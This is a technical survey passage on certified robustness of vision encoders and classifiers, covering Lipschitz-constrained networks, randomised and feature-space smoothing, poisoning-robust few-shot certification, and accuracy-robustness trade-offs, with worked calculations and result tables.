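The largest certified Lipschitz networks published in 2026 appear to be those in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which have one and two billion weights. Most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. Hu and colleagues saved computation by keeping the matrices orthogonal throughout training. Each step multiplies an orthogonal matrix W by the exponential of a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. When Δ is very small, they approximate the exponential by I + Δ + Δ²/2. The errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data they replace each W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

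LipNeXt also drops convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some of its channels one step to the side, up or down. It applies orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

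The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier certified architectures, LiResNet and BRONet, on ImageNet at a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
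| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 percentage points at this radius, but their comparison excludes BRONet trained with generated images. The larger LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as that version, and its certified accuracy is only half a point higher, though its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1, for which they trained separate networks. There, the larger LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images with 41.0% clean accuracy, while LiResNet certified 14.2% with 18.8%.

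On 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers of a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while adding more layers made little difference. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer images, going from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Generated training images overcame this limit, and a network with 512 million weights reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius.

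These radii are small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 change of 36/255 alters each pixel value by about a tenth of a grey level, and a change of 1 alters it by about two thirds of a level. Neither radius covers an attacker who can change every value by one grey level. The clean accuracy of 57.0% is also far below the 88.4% that Siméoni and colleagues obtained with an uncertified linear probe on their largest DINOv3 encoder.

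LipNeXt is a complete classifier, trained with labels for the classes it must recognise. Everything before its last layer is an encoder with L ≤ 1, so one could freeze it and train probes for other tasks, but Hu and colleagues do not test this. They leave to future work training on large collections of images and captions, which might produce a more general encoder.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

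Most large encoders are transformers, whose self-attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. To obtain one, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalisation, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and divided the dot products in attention by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d. The attention operation then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided that no input vector has a root mean square above 1.

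They also limited the weights throughout training. Their preferred optimiser, Muon, makes updates whose largest singular value is at most the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, so a matrix whose largest singular value is w has at most

w(1 − λη) + η

after the step. This is smaller than w whenever w is above 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 the largest singular value can't grow past 10. With an optimiser whose updates have no such limit, weight decay gives no guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues also designed a spectral cap, which reduces the singular values above a chosen maximum and leaves the small ones almost unchanged.

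They first tested the weight limits on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10. A network trained with Muon and the cap had an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant, while one trained with weight decay and AdamW, a more common optimiser, had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, but the first lost accuracy much more slowly under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images.

These bounds use the root mean square to measure inputs and outputs. With 3,072 input values and ten output scores, they correspond to ℓ2 constants of about 0.87 and 435. The bound fell by a factor of 500, but the true constants may differ by much less, since a product of layer constants can greatly overestimate the network's true constant. The networks were also weak classifiers, so the comparison does not show that an accurate encoder could have such a low bound.

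The Lipschitz bounds grew enormously in larger models. A transformer with about 2 million weights predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy and had a bound below 2. The table shows the results with 145 million weights and text from the internet.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Upper bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| No limit, ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |

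The network with a limit of 16 also trained on four times as much text as the others. Its bound is so large because the layers' bounds multiply. Suppose a network has 24 residual connections, each giving its block a weight of 1/24. The network has a constant of 1 if every block does, but if every block has a constant of 25, each connection can double distances, and the network's bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The bounds of attention blocks also grow with the size of their inputs, which earlier layers can increase.

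A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify robustness, but the network is probably far less sensitive than that. On one large batch of text, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. It also trained stably without layer normalisation, while a version without weight limits failed. For now, this kind of constraint is more useful for stabilising training than for certifying robustness. Brau and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

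### A perceptual metric and an encoder service

An encoder with a small Lipschitz constant can also be useful without a classifier, for example in a perceptual metric, which measures how similar two images look to a person. DreamSim, one of the best such metrics, combines the representations from several vision transformers and compares their directions, so it inherits the sensitivity of those encoders. *LipSim* (2023) aims for a provably robust perceptual metric and relies on layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Besides limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant, a robust metric that compares directions has to handle short representations, because the same displacement can turn them much further than long ones.

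*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) considers an encoder that a company runs on its own servers. Clients send images and receive representations, but never see the encoder's weights. A client can work out how far a representation may move before the client's classifier changes the label, but can't convert this distance into a perturbation size for the image. *REaaS* adds a second service for this conversion. The client sends the image and its safe distance in representation space, and the server returns a certified radius in pixel space.

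The server finds the radius by binary search. For each candidate radius, it computes an upper bound on how far the representation could move. If the bound is below the client's safe distance, the server tries a larger radius; otherwise it tries a smaller one. Suppose the safe distance is 2. If a radius of 1 gives a bound of 5, the server tries 0.5. If that gives a bound of 1.8, a radius of 0.5 is safe, and the server can look for a larger one between 0.5 and 1. The method works with any classifier for which the client can compute a safe distance, though the client has to trust the server's calculation.

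Alternatively, such a client can average its classifier's predictions over random noise added to the image, which can require 10,000 queries per test image. With the second service, the client can add the noise to the representation instead and needs only two queries, one to each service. Training saves less, a factor of 25 if the client trains for 25 passes through its data.

The returned radius is useful only if the server's bound is low, so Qu and colleagues also pretrain the encoder with a penalty on its spectral norms. In one test, encoders were pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet, and clients classified house numbers, using random noise to find their safe distances. The average certified radius was 0.011 with ordinary contrastive pretraining, 0.014 with RoCL, an adversarial version of it, and 0.275 with the spectral penalty. RoCL may still leave an encoder less fragile than ordinary pretraining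 does, because adversarial training can reduce the displacement that an attack achieves without lowering the upper bound that the server can prove. The spectral penalty lowers that bound directly.

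## Averaging an encoder over random noise

Lipschitz-constrained layers require building and training a new encoder. Someone who already has an encoder can instead get a known Lipschitz constant by adding random noise to many copies of the image, encoding each copy and averaging the representations. The average changes slowly with the image even if the encoder is very sensitive.

### Why the average is smooth

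Let ξ be Gaussian noise that changes every number in the image independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed encoder is the mean output over all such noise:

ḡ(x) = E[ g(x + ξ) ]

Suppose g never outputs a vector longer than 1. This condition is easy to meet, because many systems already rescale their representations to length 1. Moving the image slightly then changes only the weight that each output of g has in the average. For a small step in a direction v of length 1, the average changes at the rate

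(1/σ²) · E[ (ξ · v) g(x + ξ) ]

Since g(x + ξ) has length at most 1, this vector is no longer than E|ξ · v| / σ². The number ξ · v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the direction v, so its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Therefore

‖ḡ(x) − ḡ(x′)‖₂ ≤ (√(2/π) / σ) · ‖x − x′‖₂

The Lipschitz constant of the smoothed encoder is thus at most about 0.8/σ. This bound is about 1.6 at σ = 0.5, and doubling σ halves it.

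The derivation uses only the limit on the length of g's output, so the result doesn't depend on the weights, the depth or the number of pixels. It holds for transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant, and even for functions with jumps. This makes the method attractive for large frozen encoders, where multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound too large to be useful.

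Averaging also removes information. An encoder output of sin(1000x₂), which changes sign when x₂ moves by a few thousandths, becomes practically zero at σ = 0.5, whether or not it helped to predict the label. If the representations of an image's noisy copies point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average has a length much less than 1. Rescaling the average to length 1 would stretch displacements by the same factor. The noise is also strong, since a standard deviation of 0.5 is about 127 grey levels when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

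The bound limits the radius that can be certified for a linear probe. All averaged representations lie in a ball of radius 1, so two correctly labelled images of different classes can't both have margins above 1. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant therefore can't certify both images beyond a radius of 1.25σ, or 0.63 at σ = 0.5.

### Certificates for the nearest prototype

Randomised smoothing was already a standard way to certify whole classifiers. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label, and the size of the majority determines a certified radius. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to encoders and proved the Lipschitz bound above. Its classifier has only a few labelled images of each class. It averages their representations into one prototype per class, then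 assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's representation.

If c₁ is the nearest prototype and c₂ is another one, the distance from ḡ(x) to the boundary between them is

(‖ḡ(x) − c₂‖² − ‖ḡ(x) − c₁‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖)

Suppose the representation is 0.5 from c₁ and 0.7 from c₂, and the prototypes are 0.6 apart. The boundary is then 0.2 away, and at σ = 1 the certified radius is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Pautov and colleagues print the formula with the distance between the prototypes squared, which would give a boundary distance of 0.33. This mistake overstates the radius whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart. The same formula appears in their algorithm, so their certified accuracies may be too high. They also check only the two nearest prototypes, although a third class can have a closer boundary.

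Nobody can compute the mean over all noise exactly, so a program estimates it from samples. The squared distance from a sample average to a prototype is too large on average, because it includes the sampling error. To avoid this, Pautov and colleagues average two separate sets of noisy copies, subtract the prototype from each average and take the inner product of the results. The errors in the two sets are independent, so they cancel on average. Their program then computes a confidence interval for each distance and draws more noise until the intervals show which prototype is nearest. It stops without an answer after 500,000 copies, which happened for 1.2% to 3.8% of images in their tests. The resulting certificate holds only with high probability.

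### Feature-Space Smoothing

The Lipschitz bound treats all encoders alike, even though some already give stable representations under noise. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, use this stability to get a better bound. For an encoder whose outputs have length 1, they define the Gaussian robustness score

S(x) = ½ · ( 1 + E[ cos( g(x + ξ), g(x) ) ] )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A score of 1 means that noise never changes the representation, and 0.9 means that the average cosine is 0.8. For every image x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, they prove that

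cos( ḡ(x′), g(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ ) − 1

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The bound applies when Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is greater than ε/σ.

If S = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and subtracting 0.25/0.5 leaves 0.78. Φ(0.78) is about 0.783, so the cosine is at least 2 × 0.783 − 1, or about 0.57. No attacker with this budget can turn the smoothed representation more than about 56 degrees away from the original.

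The proof of the bound fixes the clean image x and gives each image y the score ½(1 + cos(g(y), g(x))), which lies between 0 and 1. S(x) is the mean score over noise centred at x. An attacker then moves the centre by ε, to x′. The mean falls furthest if every score is 0 or 1 and a flat boundary separates the two, with the ones on the side the attacker moves away from and having total probability S(x) before the move. In that case the mean falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ). Doubling the mean at x′ and subtracting 1 gives the inner product of ḡ(x′) and g(x). Since ḡ(x′) has length at most 1, the cosine between them is at least as large as this inner product when the inner product is positive.

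The Lipschitz constant alone gives a weaker guarantee. In the same example, the inner product starts at 0.8 and can fall by at most 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40, so the cosine is only guaranteed to be at least 0.40.

The bound compares the smoothed encoder's representation of the attacked image with the original encoder's representation of the clean one. A high score therefore also means that the smoothed encoder stays close to the original. This is useful for a system such as LLaVA, whose language model was trained on the original encoder's representations.

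### A denoiser and a mapper

Ordinary encoders score low under strong noise. Retraining a large encoder would take a lot of computation, so Xia and colleagues keep it frozen and add two small networks, one before it and one after it. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million weights, removes noise from the image. It is trained to reconstruct the clean image and to give the encoder an input whose representation points in the same direction as the clean image's.

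The mapper adds a correction to the encoder's output. Its training loss favours representations that point in the same direction as the clean ones and have similar means and standard deviations. The loss also penalises any correction when the noise level is zero. The theorem also covers the extended encoder if its final output has length at most 1.

Xia and colleagues call a representation protected at a given radius if the cosine is guaranteed to stay above 0.5. At S = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the representation is protected up to a radius of 0.30. The table gives the average radius for CLIP and two other encoders trained to match images with text.

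| Encoder | σ = 0.25, alone | σ = 0.25, with both networks | σ = 0.5, alone | σ = 0.5, with both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.009 | 0.363 |

Stronger noise didn't help CLIP without the added networks, because the score fell too far, but doubling the noise with them raised CLIP's average radius by 70%. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.25, adding the networks raised the share of protected CLIP images from 2.6% to 94.3%.

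The training and test photographs came from the same 50 ImageNet classes, so the networks may help less on other kinds of image. The radii also depend on an estimate of S from 10,000 noisy copies. Xia and colleagues use a lower confidence limit for ordinary randomised smoothing, but describe only the estimate for their own method. Using a standard 99.9% confidence limit would, for example, reduce S from an estimated 0.9 to about 0.88 and the radius from 0.30 to 0.25.

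### From similarity to a label

A bound on the angle gives a bound on the label if the classifier compares angles with one unit vector per class. This is how CLIP classifies images using text. Let m be the margin of the clean representation, which is the gap between two scores divided by the distance between the two class vectors. The cosine between a unit vector and the nearest unit vector on the boundary is √(1 − m²), so the label is safe while the cosine from the theorem stays above this value. Solving for the perturbation size gives

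certified radius = σ · [ Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹( (1 + √(1 − m²)) / 2 ) ]

With S = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.8, the radius is 0.22. With a margin of 0.6, the radius is zero, because the noise alone turns the representation too far for the theorem to guarantee anything.

Xia and colleagues tested this on the 50 ImageNet classes, with a small trained head on each encoder. For CLIP with both the denoiser and the mapper at σ = 0.5, they certified correct labels for 79.0% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 50.0% at a radius of 1. The average radius was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.83 they obtained with ordinary randomised smoothing. Without the two networks, it was 0.34.

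These radii are much larger than those for the representation. Xia and colleagues say this is because a representation can turn a long way without crossing a decision boundary. Under their formulas, however, this can explain a difference of at most 0.34 at σ = 0.5. If half the images have certified labels at a radius of 1, at least half should have protected representations at 0.66, but only 9.2% did at 0.625. They probably computed S from the output of the trained head, which was more stable under noise than the representation. If so, the certificate applies to the encoder and head together, and each new head needs its own noise samples.

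Guarantees were much weaker in a test without a trained head, which matched photographs from MS COCO, a collection of captioned images, to their captions by comparing image representations with text vectors. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of the clean images. At σ = 0.25, Xia and colleagues certified 10.8% of images at a radius of 0.25. Many captions are similar, so the margins are small. If two captions' vectors are 0.6 apart and their scores differ by 0.05, the margin is 0.08, and the score S must exceed 0.998 before the method can certify anything.

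### How large the radii are

The certified radii are small compared with common ℓ∞ budgets. A perturbation the size of CLIP's average radius, 0.455, changes each value by 0.3 grey levels when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The radius would have to be 1.52 to cover an attacker who can change every value by one grey level. At σ = 0.5, protecting the representation at that radius would require a score of about 0.9999. More noise would lower the required score but also hide more of the image.

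The smoothed encoder resisted attacks well beyond its certified radius, which is a lower limit. Xia and colleagues attacked the whole extended encoder with PGD and the stronger APGD, using both to turn the representation as far as possible. The table gives the share of CLIP images whose cosine stayed above 0.5 at σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 radius | Even change, in grey levels | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
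| 1 | 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 34.2% | 0.6% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.1, and 8/255 allows 12.2. Protection therefore largely disappears within the range of budgets researchers normally use. The difference between the attacks at a radius of 8 also shows how much an evaluation with the weaker one can overstate robustness.

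The same paper reports that ImageNet accuracy with CLIP stayed at 86.2% under APGD even at a radius of 16. This is weak evidence of a robust classifier, because the attack targeted the representation, not the class boundaries. Musso and colleagues found that attacks aimed at directions that separate the classes succeed more often.

### When randomness hides a weakness

A defence that draws new noise for every prediction can look stronger than it is. If an attacker computes the gradient for one noise sample, the resulting perturbation may work only for that sample. The attacker can avoid this by averaging gradients over many samples at each step, but many evaluations average over too few samples or don't average at all. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at prediction time for this reason. The problem affects accuracies measured under attack, but not the theorems, which hold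 for the exact average against any attack.

The effect can be large for encoders taken from diffusion models. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in steps, and its internal activations can serve as representations. To extract them, one normally adds a little noise to the image first. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained classifiers on such frozen representations and reported that one was 46.0% accurate under AutoAttack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report that this classifier's accuracy fell to 17.3% when the attack averaged over the randomness.

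Huang and colleagues then removed the randomness. They trained a linear probe on a frozen diffusion model for CIFAR-10 and used the same noise for every representation, so PGD could follow exact gradients. The probe was more robust than an ordinary classifier against small perturbations, but not competitive with adversarial training. So learning to remove noise seems to make an encoder somewhat less sensitive. The test doesn't measure the benefit of averaging, because a single fixed noise pattern only shifts the encoder's input.

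In *RUSH*, Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022) reported much higher robustness from noise. They pretrained a ResNet-18 by contrastive learning, adding noise to one of the two augmentations of each image. They then trained a linear classifier on noisy images with the encoder almost entirely frozen, and predicted each image's class by a vote over 64 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 87.9%, and accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 77.8% under PGD and 79.5% under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network in their comparison was far larger and had 66.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

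Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under the other attack, which is a warning sign because AutoAttack is normally stronger. This suggests that the noise still disrupted AutoAttack, even though Pang and colleagues averaged its gradients over 64 samples. They give no certified radii, and the smoothing argument can't provide one at this budget. Their noise was uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the original and shifted ranges of noisy images share less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of their volume, so the encoder's average outputs over the two ranges could be completely different.

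The same caution applies to Xia and colleagues' LLaVA tests, which used σ = 0.25 and averaged only eight noisy copies of each image. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and tried to make LLaVA name a chosen wrong class. Under the FOA attack, accuracy was 3.8% with the original encoder, 24.8% with FARE and 87.2% with the smoothed encoder. Averaging alone, without the denoiser and the mapper, gave 70.4%. FARE was at a disadvantage because Schlarmann and colleagues trained it to resist changes of at most 4/255.

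The attacks on LLaVA were probably far from the worst case. With the smoothed encoder, the cosine between clean and attacked representations still averaged 0.60 under FOA. In the CLIP test, APGD lowered it below 0.5 for almost every image, even though the noise was twice as strong and should have given more protection. APGD also had a smaller budget, an ℓ2 radius of 16, whereas FOA's budget of 16/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 24 on a 224 × 224 image. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different outputs of the encoder, but an attack that changes LLaVA's representations as much as APGD changed CLIP's might reduce LLaVA's accuracy much further.

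### Poisoned training examples

A smoothed encoder can also protect a classifier from altered training images. Someone who builds a classifier from ten examples per class may collect them from the internet, where an attacker could have changed some. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called LeFCert, which measures the distances from a new image to the examples of each class and from those examples to a text vector for the class name. It then discards the largest and smallest distances. A few bad examples can shift the remaining distances only by a limited amount, so LeFCert can certify the label without smoothing. In the main tests, with five classes, it could certify labels only when the attacker had replaced at most four examples.

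A variant called LeFCert-L assumes that each altered example is within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from the original. Smoothing the encoder with σ = 1 keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 0.8, so each altered representation moves by at most 0.08 and no distance changes by more than that. LeFCert-LD also uses a diffusion model to denoise each copy before encoding it. The table gives the results on Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

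| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 3 altered examples | Certified, 7 altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert | 98% | 92% | 0% |
| LeFCert-L | 84% | 42% | 8% |
| LeFCert-LD | 96% | 74% | 48% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the basic method lets the attacker change an example completely, while a change of 0.1 spread over a 224 × 224 image is about a fifteenth of a grey level. Each figure also comes from only 50 test images. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet itself, which probably helped. On CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, Lai and colleagues had to train their own diffusion model, and clean accuracy was 68% with it and 76% without it. None of these guarantees covers an attacker who alters the test image.

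### The cost of sampling

A smoothed encoder has to encode every image many times. For representations of length 1, the mean squared distance between the average of n noisy copies and the true average is

( 1 − ‖ḡ(x)‖² ) / n

If the true average has length 0.8, the typical error is 0.21 with 8 copies, 0.019 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 10,000. An error of 0.21 is as large as many margins, so a system that uses 8 copies doesn't have the guarantee that the theorem gives for the exact average.

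Eight copies are at least practical. On one graphics card, Xia and colleagues' version of LLaVA took 0.53 seconds per image with one copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64. The increase is small because the language model still runs only once. Certification needs far more copies. Pautov and colleagues' encoder had only four convolutional layers, but their procedure still took 4.7 seconds per image when it drew noise in batches of 100,000. Lai and colleagues report a running time of about an hour for LeFCert-LD on Tiered-ImageNet with 1,000 copies per image, compared with 51 seconds without the diffusion model. They give these times for ten classification tasks in their table, but for one task in their text.

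Adding the noise after the encoder avoids most of this computation, because the encoder then runs only once. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) splits a network into an encoder and a classifier and applies randomised smoothing only to the classifier. This certifies a radius in representation space. The encoder consists of orthogonal layers, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the same radius holds for the image.

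The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. They moved the noise further into the network by making more of its 18 layers orthogonal.

| Where the noise enters | Time per image | Average certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the pixels | 12.7 s | 0.564 | 68.2% |
| After 9 orthogonal layers | 7.8 s | 0.533 | 66.7% |
| After 13 orthogonal layers | 5.8 s | 0.485 | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, the method roughly halved the time per image, from about 90 seconds to 48. Zeng and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and can represent fewer functions.

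This shortcut doesn't work with an ordinary frozen encoder, because its Lipschitz constant is unknown or the only known upper bound is huge, and dividing by that bound leaves almost no certified radius. Adding noise to the pixels works with any encoder, but requires thousands of passes through it for each certificate.

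## What smoothness costs, and whether it survives adaptation

Most of the methods described so far reduce clean accuracy. Some researchers think this loss is unavoidable for any robust classifier, while others attribute it to current training methods. With a frozen encoder, accuracy can also suffer later, when a new task depends on details that the encoder has smoothed away. If someone fine-tunes the encoder for that task, it may stop being smooth.

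### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. On its fitted curve, fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes an ℓ∞ change about a third as large as fooling one with 60% accuracy. This is only a correlation across different architectures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that the data themselves can make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

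Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability 0.95 and its negative otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number η times the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. For an input in class +1, an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.06 moves this average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the average is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

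No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here, because one with clean accuracy 1 − q has robust accuracy of at most 19q. The attack gives the weak features of a −1 input exactly the distribution they have in clean +1 inputs. Only the strong feature's distribution still differs, and each of its values is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely in the attacked input as in the clean one. When the classifier outputs −1 for an input, it is right if the input is an attacked −1 and wrong if it is a clean +1. It can therefore be right under attack at most 19 times as often as it is wrong on clean inputs. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it was trained on.

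### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that common image datasets don't have this structure. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
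|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't move two images of different classes to the same point.

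A smooth function can separate two classes that lie far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved the same for any number of classes, provided that all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A dog image is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2r from the cats. Each distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and the dogs remain closest. If the CIFAR-10 figure held for all possible images, r would be about 27 grey levels. The theorem doesn't apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because its Gaussian features overlap between classes.

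The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Constructing it requires every possible member of each class, and a dataset contains only a sample. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every cat in the training set and even further from every dog.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that learning is indeed the difficulty. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy, 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and an estimated local Lipschitz constant of 426. Adversarial training reduced the constant to 26 and gave 83.5% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy. The same adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but much of this accuracy and robustness did not carry over to new images.

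Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. Adding dropout to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the local constant from 13 to 8, with no loss of clean accuracy. With ordinary adversarial training, dropout improved clean accuracy but not robustness. The attack used only 10 steps, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

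*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to poor generalisation to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with the best ordinary ones and reports that recent robust models are closer in clean accuracy than early ones were, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Fitting data smoothly takes more weights

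A network may also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any function that fits its training data too closely. For n training examples with d numbers each, and a function with p adjustable weights, the bound is

L ≥ c · (a / √v) · √(nd / p)

Here v is the variance of the noise in the labels, the function's mean squared error on the training data is v − a, and c stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The law rests on three assumptions:

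- The labels are noisy, and the function fits them more closely than the noise level, so a is positive.
- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property.
- The weights have a limited size, and the function's output changes gradually with them.

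Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L can't take both values often. One of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²), so the chance that the function fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, p weights can produce about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

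Fitting n examples takes about n weights, but fitting them with a bounded L takes about nd. For 50,000 color images of 32 × 32 pixels, nd is 154 million. If a network has a hundredth as many weights, the factor √(nd/p) is 10. The law is close to the best possible, since a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training example, can fit the data with a bounded L and n(d + 1) weights.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion weights, but call such estimates highly speculative. They replace d with an effective dimension because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and they assume this dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million weights, fewer than many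 existing networks have.

The isoperimetry assumption also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general distributions, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one to the usual classification losses and a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution. For 14 million images of 150,528 numbers each, n^(1/d) is 1.0001, so this bound hardly restricts L.

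The law applies to an encoder and classifier trained together on noisy labels. If the encoder was frozen before the labels of a new task existed, only the probe's weights count towards p. The law then doesn't rule out an accurate probe on a smooth encoder. It implies only that a probe that fits label noise must be steep, which on a smooth encoder requires large weights and leaves narrow margins.

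### Details that a later task needs

The smooth classifier of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues depends on knowing the classes, but the developer of a general encoder has to decide which differences to smooth away before anyone has chosen the classes. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, give an extreme example in which the class depends on a single pixel, whose value differs by δ between the two classes. A standard encoder should allow perfect accuracy for any δ, but one that ignores every change up to ε will fail if δ is smaller than ε.

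A more realistic case is a scratch on a product that changes 100 pixels by 0.1 in each colour channel. Its ℓ2 length is 1.7, so training an encoder to be insensitive to changes of up to 3 also makes it insensitive to the scratch. If a scratched and a flawless product get the same representation, no probe can distinguish them. If the encoder only shrinks the difference, larger probe weights can compensate, but the margins are narrower and other variation between images can hide the scratch. This may explain why the robust CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained with a budget of 4/255 did no better than chance at recognising tumours in clean images of tissue samples.

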